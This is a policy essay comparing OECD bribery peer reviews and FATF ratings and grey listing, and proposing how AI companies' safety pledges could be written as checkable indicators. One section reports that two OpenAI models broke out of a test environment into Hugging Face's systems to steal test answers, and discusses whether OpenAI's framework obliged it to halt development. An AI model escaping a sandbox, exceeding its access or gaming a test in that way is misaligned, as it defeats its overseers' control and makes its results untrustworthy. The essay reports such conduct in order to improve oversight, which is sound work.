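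AI pledges are not legally binding, but the signatories agreed to the text and reviewers can hold them to it. The OECD Working Group on Bribery already does something similar when it reviews how countries carry out the 2021 Anti-Bribery Recommendation, which is also not legally binding, using the same procedure as for the Anti-Bribery Convention. AI pledges lack an equivalent of the Convention's Article 12, which obliges the parties to cooperate in monitoring. A company can sign a pledge and then refuse the review, so the pledge itself should include a duty to take part.

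### Does peer review change policy?

Jongen invited nearly everyone who took part in the Working Group between January 2014 and June 2015 to answer an online survey. Of the 192 people invited, 74 replied, 66 of them national delegates and eight OECD staff. She also conducted 17 interviews between 2014 and 2020.

| Survey question | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| It would be hard to learn about other countries' practices without the group | 84% agreed |
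| The group successfully exerts pressure between states | 76% "to a large extent" or "completely" |
| The group successfully exerts public pressure | 51% "to a large extent" or "completely" |
| I feel under pressure to implement its recommendations (delegates only) | 90% agreed |
| Its reports give an accurate overview of countries' performance | 72% "to a large extent" or "completely" |

These are the opinions of insiders, who have some reason to think well of their own work, and most of those invited did not reply. Jongen does not claim that the reviews caused reforms. Countries may have planned the reforms anyway, and several other bodies review their anti-corruption laws at the same time.

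The enforcement record is less encouraging. Jongen cites an OECD publication showing that 21 of the 44 countries then in the group had never concluded a foreign bribery case. Transparency International counted seven countries actively enforcing the Convention in 2018 and four in 2020, although six others had increased their efforts.

The interviews help explain the gap. Delegates felt the pressure in Paris, but colleagues in other ministries often did not. One delegate told their government about a negative report and found that it "hardly caused a stir". Threats sometimes worked better, particularly the threat of a repeat review, which takes up a lot of officials' time. Jongen credits a threat to blacklist British companies with the overhaul that produced the UK Bribery Act. But that law also followed a bribery scandal, and Germany stepped up its enforcement after one at Siemens. Reviews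 may matter most after a scandal, because the reviewers have already worked out what needs to change.

There is little evidence on whether companies pay fewer bribes. Jongen points to one exception, a survey experiment in Vietnam by Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky. It found less bribery among multinationals subject to the Convention than among those from countries outside it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single study in one country.

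### Known weaknesses

Delegates told Jongen that countries sometimes try to soften recommendations to partners with whom they have close economic, historical or political ties. Consensus minus one does not fully prevent this, because a single ally can in principle still hold out for milder wording. Jongen also cites research on UN human rights reviews that found strategic partners criticise each other less often but take the criticism more seriously.

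Governments also bargain over the text. One delegate said the group sometimes spent longer negotiating the press statement than the report. This makes sense for governments, because far more people will read the press statement.

The quality of the reviews depends heavily on the secretariat. Several delegates credited its staff with keeping reports accurate and consistent. The secretariat also looks for evidence itself. According to Bozkurt, Turkish embassies reported no new bribery allegations after the 2024 report, while the OECD's own monitoring found three. Without such a secretariat, the group would have depended much more on what Türkiye chose to tell it.

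### If AI companies reviewed each other

Competition might help at first. A company that skips safety testing saves time and money and can gain on its rivals, much as an exporter that pays bribes can gain on honest ones. Companies that do the testing would then have a reason to expose those that don't. But they might equally settle on an undemanding standard that suits them all, or use their findings to disparage a competitor. Rivals who review each other also run antitrust risks.

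The small number of companies is a bigger problem. Six companies signed the White House accord. If two of them examined each signatory, the examiners would come from only five rivals, whereas Türkiye's two came from a pool of 45 other countries. By the third round, every company would face at least one examiner that had reviewed it before. Some pairs would probably end up reviewing each other and could trade leniency. Under consensus minus one, each of the other five companies could also veto the findings. A majority vote, or having independent staff sign the findings, would be safer.

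Secrecy is probably the decisive objection to having AI companies review each other. A government usually loses little when a foreign prosecutor learns how it investigates bribery, and it may gain a contact for its next cross-border case. But the evidence of whether an AI company keeps its pledges includes security arrangements and test results for unreleased models, which are valuable to competitors. The OECD's workaround of sharing sensitive material orally would not help, because a rival's engineer could remember it.

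It therefore seems better for independent staff to see the evidence and draft the findings, and for the other companies to debate a version with the secrets removed. Those companies could still contribute a good deal, because few outsiders can judge as well whether a rival's testing procedure is serious. The staff could sit at the OECD, which already runs a reporting framework for AI developers, but they would need the money and standing to do more than collect reports.

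Companies might also send their safety staff to the meetings and leave the decisions to executives who never attend, which would repeat the problem that Jongen's delegates described. The pledge could require a senior executive or board member to answer for the company in person. The due diligence warning would be fairly easy to adapt, since it needs no legal power and works as long as customers, insurers and investors pay attention to it. But the Working Group issued its warning more than seven years after it threatened to send a mission to Ankara, and an AI review body would have to move much faster.

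## How the Financial Action Task Force rates and lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 countries and jurisdictions have committed to its standards, according to FATF, and governments check one another's compliance through FATF or one of its regional partner bodies.

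As in the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, officials from other countries do most of the reviewing. But FATF also gives each country two sets of grades. Under fixed rules, poor grades lead to closer monitoring and, in the worst cases, a place on a public list that banks around the world consult. Because FATF wrote the standards, its assessors can judge whether a country is doing enough, which reviewers under the Paris Agreement are not allowed to do.

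### From scoping to publication

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations. A full evaluation takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF (2022) set out the steps in its procedures for the current round, and FATF has since amended those procedures.

The team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. They come mainly from member governments and must complete a training course first. The country under review has no say in who they are.

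The assessors begin by examining the country's risks. At least seven months before their visit, the country sends them information about its laws and the threats it faces, and other governments can report how well it has cooperated with them. The team then writes a short scoping note on which areas deserve more or less attention. The country and a panel of outside reviewers comment on the note, but the team makes the final decision.

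The team then does a desk review of the country's laws, which FATF calls technical compliance. It reassesses each recommendation where the country has changed its rules or FATF has changed the standard, and normally keeps the old grades for the rest. It marks each detailed requirement as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count, so a bill still before parliament can't raise a grade. The country gets about three weeks to comment on each of two drafts.

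The visit lasts around 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them spent in meetings. Its main purpose is to find out whether the laws work in practice. The team meets ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. If officials' presence might inhibit a firm, the assessors should generally be able to see it alone, unlike in the OECD's bribery reviews. Before leaving, the team gives the government a written summary of its main findings.

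At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the final debate. The assessors have six weeks to write a first draft, the country has four weeks to comment, and the assessors have four more weeks to revise. Three reviewers from countries that supplied no assessors, or from partner bodies, then spend three weeks checking whether the evidence supports the grades and whether FATF has treated similar cases in the same way. They can't change the report, but the assessors must tell the members how they responded to the reviewers' comments. The assessors and the country also meet in person to try to resolve their disagreements.

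FATF's members debate the report at one of their three plenary meetings a year. They spend three to four hours on each country, mostly on a list of five to seven disputed points. They can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote. A single ally therefore can't hold out for a milder verdict, as it can at the OECD, because any member who agrees with the assessors can block the change. Letting the assessors' findings stand unless there is a consensus to change them seems a better default for any stocktake in which members have reasons to be lenient with each other.

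After the debate, countries across the wider network check the report for quality and consistency. FATF usually publishes it about two months after the debate. Members adopted Canada's report in June 2026, and FATF published it at the end of September.

Throughout the process, the country has to prove that it complies. A country that can't do this gets no credit for compliance, so FATF doesn't use a mark like "not shown". This is reasonable when a government has agreed to supply the evidence and has had several chances to do so, but it would be harsher on an AI company whose pledge never mentioned evidence.

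FATF has also closed off the easiest ways to avoid a bad report. If a government misses its deadlines, the team can finish the report with the information it has. A country that joins neither FATF nor a regional body, or that blocks timely publication of its report, can face the same special review as a country with very poor grades.

### Two scores for each country

FATF grades a country's technical compliance with each of its 40 recommendations on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". It also grades effectiveness on 11 outcomes that a working system should produce, rating each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate grade means that the country achieves the outcome to some extent but needs major improvements.

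For example, one recommendation requires countries to make money laundering a crime, and one of the outcomes is that the authorities investigate and prosecute it. A parliament can satisfy the recommendation with a single law, but the outcome also requires trained investigators, prosecutors willing to bring difficult cases, and banks that report suspicious payments.

Türkiye's results show how far apart the two scores can be. FATF's members adopted its report in June 2026, about three weeks before the OECD issued its warning over foreign bribery. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*, Türkiye was compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 recommendations and partially compliant with two. On effectiveness, it got a substantial grade for three of the 11 outcomes and a moderate grade, which means major improvements are needed, for the other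 eight. The finance ministry said the findings confirmed that the country had no strategic deficiencies, which a reader who saw only the first score might accept.

Rich countries with long-established financial regulators can get similar results. Austria also got eight moderate grades in FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026). Canada did somewhat better in the ratings FATF (2026) published in September.

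| Country (2026 report) | High | Substantial | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Türkiye | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The same gap appears across the whole system. FATF's 2022 report on its previous round found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness of FATF Standards* (2022). But CoinGeek, a digital currency news site, reported that the figure for effectiveness was only 21 per cent. The weak points in the law firm's summary included finding out who really owns a company and investigating and prosecuting offences.

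Over a decade of reviews, countries' laws improved greatly, but most countries still couldn't show that the laws worked well. Part of the gap may reflect a harder test, and new laws take time to produce convictions. Anyone running an AI stocktake should likewise expect safety frameworks to improve faster than the practices they describe. If the review body combined both in one score, better documents could hide a lack of progress in practice.

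### What the fifth round changed

FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024 and adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025. Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average. The new one should take six, which is still very slow by the standards of AI but means that fewer countries will have outdated ratings.

The bigger change is to the follow-up. Each country that needs one now gets a roadmap of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. When FATF publishes a member's report, its president sends the roadmap to the responsible minister. The country then has three years to act, after which each action is marked as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If any action falls short of "largely addressed", the plenary applies escalating measures, starting with a high-level mission within six months. Later steps may include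 raising its concerns in public (FATF 2022).

The roadmap is far shorter than the OECD's list of recommendations to Türkiye on foreign bribery. A short list makes it harder for a government to complete only the easy items and present the number completed as progress, though it does not guarantee better results.

FATF also wanted assessors to concentrate on the largest risks. In its account of the changes, it warned against focusing on lower-risk areas where it is easier to start investigations and win convictions. Police who need good figures can get them by prosecuting small cases. Similarly, an AI company could run many tests for minor harms and few for the dangers its pledge was meant to address.

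The round includes the United States, which FATF's assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), less than two months after the country left the Paris Agreement. A government that rejects one review may therefore accept another if it thinks its interests are at stake.

### How a country gets onto the grey list

The grades determine how closely FATF watches a country afterwards. Six of the 40 recommendations carry extra weight. They cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, and the duties of banks to check their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. The table gives the thresholds, and a row applies to any country that meets at least one of its conditions.

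| Grades | What follows |
|---|---|
| None of the conditions below | Regular follow-up: the country reports on itself after three years |
| One non-compliant grade; five partially compliant grades; a partially compliant grade on any of the six key recommendations; six moderate outcomes; or one low outcome | Enhanced follow-up: experts from other countries check its progress after three years |
| Fifteen recommendations at partially compliant or worse; three of the six key recommendations at that level; nine outcomes at moderate or low, with at least two low; or six low outcomes | Referral to the group that handles listings |

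Austria's eight moderate grades therefore put it in enhanced follow-up. The Turkish ministry's claim that Türkiye faced no risk of being listed also fits these rules, because it had one moderate grade too few and no low grades.

After a referral, a country normally has a year, called the observation period, to work on its roadmap before it can be listed. A regional group of experts then examines the results. If the country has fully or largely dealt with every action, it leaves the process. Otherwise, the experts draw up a revised roadmap with deadlines, and FATF asks for a commitment from senior politicians. Once the plenary adopts the roadmap, FATF publicly adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

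Since October 2024, FATF has reserved this process mainly for countries that could do more damage. FATF (2024) said it would prioritize its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from $5 billion in its 2022 text.

In June 2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the list and removed Algeria and Namibia (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Both removed countries had dealt with the deficiencies in their action plans (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2026). The list then had 22 countries (Sanction Scanner, *FATF Plenary June 2026*, 2026). In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

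To get off the list, a country must complete its roadmap and then host another visit. A team of at least five people visits, normally for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that politicians intend to keep them. A review of AI pledges could also check that a change will last before it closes a finding.

If a country stalls, FATF may call on its members to have their banks make extra checks on business with that country, and later to apply countermeasures, which restrict dealings more severely. North Korea and Iran are subject to countermeasures, and Myanmar to extra checks. These three make up what people call the black list. In October 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that FATF had put Vietnam, which was still on the grey list, on notice for slow reform.

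### What a listing costs

The pressure on listed countries comes from banks and investors. FATF cannot fine a country, and its grey list does not by itself call for extra checks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October 2026 changes, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when they review their risk policies. A bank that has to justify those policies to a regulator has good reason to be careful with a listed country, and often the simplest way is to do less business there.

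Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) compared listed countries with others between 2010 and 2015. International banks moved resources away from listed countries, and those countries became significantly more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing. Morse concluded that banks can enforce international rules if the body making the list is credible and the countries on it compete for capital.

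She measured whether countries adopted laws, the part of the system where they have done best anyway. Her study is therefore good evidence that listing changes statutes, but weaker evidence that it changes what police and prosecutors do.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The paper uses data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

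The effect is very large for a list with no sanctions attached, but the exact number calls for some caution because countries aren't listed at random. A government too weak to police its banks may also be losing investors for other reasons, and statistical controls can only remove measured influences. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with Morse's findings about banks, and governments behave as if a listing were expensive. The Turkish ministry, for example, quickly told the public that the country faced no such risk.

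### Objections to the system

Critics have long accused FATF of rewarding countries for formal compliance, and FATF has largely agreed. In its description of mutual evaluations, it says that they used to focus mainly on laws and that experience showed this was not enough. FATF responded by adding an effectiveness score, and the low results suggest that assessors are willing to give poor grades to countries with good laws. But countries could also earn good effectiveness scores without being effective, if officials learn which statistics and case studies assessors like to see.

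A more serious objection concerns poorer countries. If the IMF estimate is roughly right, a listing can cost a country far more than the reforms would, and the people who lose jobs or credit had no part in the failings. Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, acknowledged that listing often hampers investment and borrowing, according to AML Analytics' *New FATF president announces grey list changes for low income countries* (2024). She estimated that the 2024 criteria could cut the number of listed countries by 47 per cent.

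Those criteria protect some of the poorest countries less than FATF's announcement suggested. FATF said it would not give priority to reviewing countries the UN classes as least developed unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. But under FATF's procedures in force after the change, a least developed country above the $10 billion line escapes priority review only if members reach a consensus that its risk is *not* significant, so a single objection could keep it in the process. Such a country may get two years to improve instead of one. The choice of default matters when drafting review procedures because it often decides the outcome when members disagree.

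Others think FATF is too easy on rich countries. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, said that FATF should also hold international financial centres to higher standards, because they "continue to facilitate global illicit flows" (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). Money stolen in a poor country often ends up in a rich one, so it seems perverse to punish only the poor country.

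Charities also complain that a bank worried about terrorist financing can protect itself by refusing to transfer aid money to a conflict zone, even when the charity has done nothing wrong. In June 2026, FATF amended its recommendation on terrorist sanctions to shield humanitarian aid from such side effects, according to Sanction Scanner. Banks still have a reason to refuse, because they suffer the consequences if a payment goes to the wrong people but almost none if an aid shipment never leaves. It is too early to know whether they will behave differently.

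Outsiders can't easily judge how much political bargaining affects the grades, because FATF keeps its discussions and drafts confidential, including any attempts by governments to change a grade. The thresholds give governments a reason to try. Canada had five moderate outcomes, and a sixth would have been enough to put it in enhanced follow-up. The grades have some protection, since only a consensus can overturn the assessors. In listing decisions, though, the need for consensus can also help a country's friends protect it, because its status stays the same if neither the regional experts nor the members above them can agree on a proposal. A government can also nominate another for review on the basis of "direct and specific knowledge", which could help catch problems that good paperwork hides but could also be used against a rival.

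Finally, nobody has shown that the system reduces crime. Launderers hide their transactions, so there is no reliable total to track from year to year. The effectiveness grades are based largely on what the authorities do, such as prosecuting people and confiscating assets. A rise in convictions could mean that the police have improved or that there is more laundering. Supporters can reasonably reply that a country that never prosecutes anyone is unlikely to deter many criminals. That makes effectiveness a better measure than laws alone, but it still doesn't directly measure the reduction in crime that governments care about. Reviewers of AI pledges will have the same problem showing that the pledges prevent disasters, because those disasters have not happened.

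### Who would act on a list of AI companies?

FATF's ratings matter because banks read them, partly because their own regulators expect them to. The ratings are also public, comparable between countries and tied to known consequences. A review of AI pledges could copy those three features fairly easily, but getting readers like the banks would be harder.

AI has no close equivalent of the banks. Insurers, large business customers and investors could use a stocktake's findings, but regulators generally don't ask them to, and a customer doesn't usually risk its own licence by buying from a developer with poor marks. Government purchasing is probably the nearest substitute. A government could tell its buyers to consider the findings before signing a contract, much as FinCEN does with banks, without making the pledges binding.

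Some of the conditions Morse identified do apply. The leading AI developers compete for capital and for business customers, and a customer can often switch to a rival's model more easily than a country can find new lenders. But the IMF estimate comes from emerging and developing economies, many of which need foreign money badly, so it is weak evidence of how a dominant company with plenty of willing investors would react. A poor mark would affect those investors only if they believed it pointed to future losses, such as lost contracts or higher insurance premiums, and few buyers or insurers have given them reason to believe that.

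## Turning a pledge into statements that can be found false

FATF's assessors can mark a requirement as met or not met because FATF wrote its standards to be assessed. The drafters of the main AI pledges mostly did not write them this way, so a review body has to turn the pledges into indicators afterwards. Anyone drafting a new pledge can write the indicators before the signing, when the companies can still object to the wording.

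A pledge is checkable once it names seven things.

| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to do it, and which person answers for it? |
| Act | What will they do, or refrain from doing? |
| Object | Which models does it cover? |
| Threshold | How much is enough, or what triggers the duty? |
| Date | By when, or how often? |
| Evidence | Which record would show it, and who may see that record? |
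| Failure | What finding would mean that the company broke the promise? |

Starting at the bottom of the table is probably easiest. If the drafters can't describe a breach, filling in the other rows won't help much.

### A vague pledge: "empowering trust and safety teams"

In the 2023 White House text, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products and harm to its users), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The sentence has an actor and something like an act, but no object, threshold, date, evidence or description of failure. It has no object because the scope clause applies only to commitments that mention particular models, and this one mentions none.

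Wang and colleagues had to supply the missing parts themselves. In their scoring, a company passed if its public documents mentioned a trust and safety team and showed that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Two of the 16 companies passed, Google because its team reviewed products before launch and Inflection because its team could block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. These decisions are defensible, but other researchers might have credited the committee, and OpenAI could fairly object that it never agreed to the criteria.

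A checkable version might read:

> From 1 January 2027, the company will not release a new general-purpose model to the public until the head of its trust and safety team has approved the release in writing, or the chief executive has overruled the team in writing and sent the reasons to the board. The company will keep these records for three years and show them to the reviewer.

The company would fail if even one release had no approval or overruling dated before it. To check this, the reviewer needs only the public list of releases and the records. If the company refuses to hand over the records, it has broken its promise to show them, and the reviewer marks that part "not met". The claim that the team approved the releases remains "not shown".

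The phrase "new general-purpose model" is still a weak spot in this wording, because developers often update a model without renaming it. A rule based on version numbers is easy to check, but a developer can avoid it by keeping the old number. A rule based on test scores is harder to avoid, but checking it may require non-public evidence. The drafters have to choose one of these rules and put it in writing.

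The new version also covers less than the old one, because a team can have the power to block a release but too few staff to examine it. A second indicator could cover the team's budget. The power to delay a release still seems the best part of "empowering" to start with, because a large team has little power if managers ignore it.

### A sharper pledge: holding back a dangerous model

The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risk stays above the company's own thresholds is much closer to checkable. AGORA's copy adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should assess this or how soon.

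OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much can depend on those gaps. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models for cybersecurity danger, with "high" and "critical" as the top two ratings. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated high for this danger. The Midas Project said that the framework then required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

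Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which the model had not shown it could do. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitutes. It also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

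In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model rated critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model could reach that rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had reached it. One of them, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the attack may not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating and said a review was under way.

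The word "specified" is a problem too. Calvin took the framework to require the safeguards to be in place before development continued. But read literally, the sentence lets OpenAI resume work once it has written down what the safeguards should be.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a different model, the then unreleased Astra, might meet the critical threshold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026). So OpenAI was willing to apply its top rating, but in July nobody outside the company could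 show whether the framework required it to stop work on the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

The table fills the gaps in the Seoul promise, using cybersecurity as the example. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Seoul text | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each signatory | The company, with a named executive who signs each decision |
| Act | Not develop or deploy the model | Stop training the model, and stop using it for anything except safety tests |
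| Object | Frontier models and systems | Any model, released or not, that beats the company's best released model on a published set of tests |
| Threshold | The company's own | Without human guidance, the model breaks into a system on a published list through an unknown flaw, in a test or by accident |
| Date | None | Publish a decision within 14 days of the evidence, and stop within a day of deciding that the model crossed the threshold |
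| Evidence | General duty to be transparent | Test logs, the signed decision and records of computing use |
| Failure | Not stated | No decision by day 15, or records showing that training went on after the deadline to stop |

The deadline for a decision is probably the most useful part of the promise. A company can't avoid a finding by leaving the question open, and outsiders can check whether it met the deadline without seeing any secrets. Checking the rest of the promise requires a reviewer with access to the company's records. The list of systems would need regular updating, and a company might train its models on the listed systems' defences or avoid testing against them. Counting accidents as evidence helps when a company avoids testing.

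### What happened when researchers scored a whole set of pledges

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford ran the fullest test so far of whether outsiders can score AI pledges. They split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on each.

The four researchers used only what the companies themselves had published up to the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They collected the main documents for each company, ran a standard query for every pair of company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search tool, and read the pages it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model. Two of the researchers then scored all 480 pairs separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score. Where the two disagreed, all four discussed the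 case and settled on a final score.

Companies passed 53 per cent of the indicators on average, with scores ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
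| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the others. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which accounts for only a small part of that gap.

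These scores describe 2024. The companies have since replaced the models involved, such as OpenAI's o1, and may have changed what they do and what they publish, so the scores are not a sound basis for judging a company today. They are still useful as evidence about the wording of the pledges.

The companies and the researchers sometimes interpreted the same words differently. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who report security flaws, but the researchers gave it none because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems. In both cases, one more sentence in the pledge could have settled the question.

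### Agreement between raters as a test of wording

Before any discussion, the two raters gave the same score in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6 per cent). Wang and colleagues call this agreement substantial, and name ambiguous commitments as a core source of the disagreements, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents.

The raw figure flatters the wording, because two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict:

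kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater said yes about 53 per cent of the time. By chance, both would say yes in 28 per cent of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both would say no in 22 per cent (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree in about 50 per cent. The observed agreement was 75.6 per cent, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

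The 53 per cent is an assumption, because it is the share of yes scores after the discussion and the raters' initial share may have been different. If both had initially said yes 70 per cent of the time, kappa would be 0.42. On a common scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, that is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60), and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

Coders have agreed more closely in other studies of AI documents. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two outside coders scored 11 AI benchmarks on eight dimensions and agreed in 81 of 88 cases, a kappa of 0.85. They used a rubric fixed in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues refined their criteria as disagreements came up. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers who coded developers' reports and later evaluations agreed exactly in 85 per cent of cases. Each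 study scored different material, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the wording of the pledges, but it does suggest that reviewers can do better than 0.51.

The kind of evidence also seems to matter. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes two assessors who scored security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on only 60 per cent of 30 scores, though nearly all the rest were one step apart. Their disagreements clustered where a document described a practice but there was no separate record to inspect. For example, a project's documents might mention scanning for security flaws when nothing showed that the scan was required. This is the main reason to name the record in the pledge.

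Anyone drafting a pledge should therefore test the wording, before a company signs it, on two raters who did not help write it. Each rater scores the same 20 or 30 short case files alone. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends calculating agreement before the raters discuss their differences, since afterwards the figure mostly measures how well they persuade each other. For scales with several ordered steps, it suggests a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

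Some of the case files should be invented and contain clear breaches. If nearly every case is a pass, chance agreement is very high and kappa is not very informative. Two raters who each say yes 95 per cent of the time would agree in about 90 per cent of cases by chance.

The drafters should also check agreement on each indicator separately. In the benchmark study, kappa was 1.00 for three of the eight dimensions and 0.58 for the worst, a difference the overall figure did not show. With so few cases per indicator, each kappa is only a rough estimate, so the list of disagreements will probably be more useful. The drafters can ask both raters why they chose their answers, rewrite the sentence and try it on two new people.

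A trial like this would take a few people perhaps a week or two. Two raters with a file on GPT-5.3-Codex would quite possibly have disagreed about whether the extra safeguards applied, and OpenAI could have fixed the sentence before it mattered. High agreement doesn't prove that an indicator is good, though, since raters can agree perfectly on a trivial question.

### When a pledge does not apply, and when the evidence is missing

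Wang and colleagues gave two averages for model weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section. The detailed scores in the full version of the paper support the higher figure, with 11 passes out of a possible 48. The overall average of 53 per cent also depends on those 11 passes.

But three of the 11 went to Palantir, a data analysis company, which passed by default because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. Scoring Palantir at zero gives 8 out of 48, or 17 per cent. The abstract probably reflects an earlier round of scoring, since the paper also lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero. The lower figure is closer to what the researchers found in documents. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 18 per cent, which seems the fairest summary.

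The same thing happened on a larger scale with the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced either, and each got full marks on all four indicators by default. The eight companies that did have such models averaged about 84 per cent, so the commitment would have scored well anyway, but the default passes affect comparisons between companies. In the detailed scores, Palantir passed 14 of 30 indicators and Adobe passed 11. Without its seven default passes, Palantir has 7 out of 23, or 30 per cent, and falls behind Adobe's 37 per cent. Across all companies, default passes account for 35 of the 256 passes, and removing them lowers the overall pass rate from 53 per cent to just under 50.

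An indicator that does not apply to a company must not count as a pass. The reviewer should exclude it from both the passes and the total and publish the reason, much as countries enter "NO" in their emissions tables for an activity that does not occur. The reviewer should decide which indicators apply, because companies will have an incentive to claim that awkward ones don't. Better still, the pledge can specify this in advance. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the industry. The White House did this in 2024 with pledges against sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties.

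The other design rule is that a lack of public evidence must not count as a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish evidence of what they did. That commitment accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and 40 of the 224 zeros. In a stocktake, reviewers would mark most of the other 184 zeros "not shown".

This rule could reward silence, because a company that publishes nothing would never get a "not met". The pledge can avoid this by making disclosure a separate promise, as in the trust and safety example, with a named record and a date. If the company then publishes nothing, the reviewer can mark that promise "not met" without guessing whether it kept the others.

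### Would companies still sign?

Precise pledges may attract fewer signatories. A company's lawyers will accept a vague word like "empowering" more readily than a clause with a deadline their client could be shown to have missed, and in most countries a government that wants a joint announcement cannot force companies to sign.

The evidence from AI is limited but not discouraging. More companies signed the Seoul commitments, which included a dated promise to publish a framework, than the looser White House pledges. But the Seoul text also gave companies a lot of room to set their own thresholds, and according to METR's list, some signatories never published a framework. A stricter text might have kept those companies from signing. That would not obviously have been a loss, because a signature from a company that does nothing makes the pledge look more widely kept than it is.

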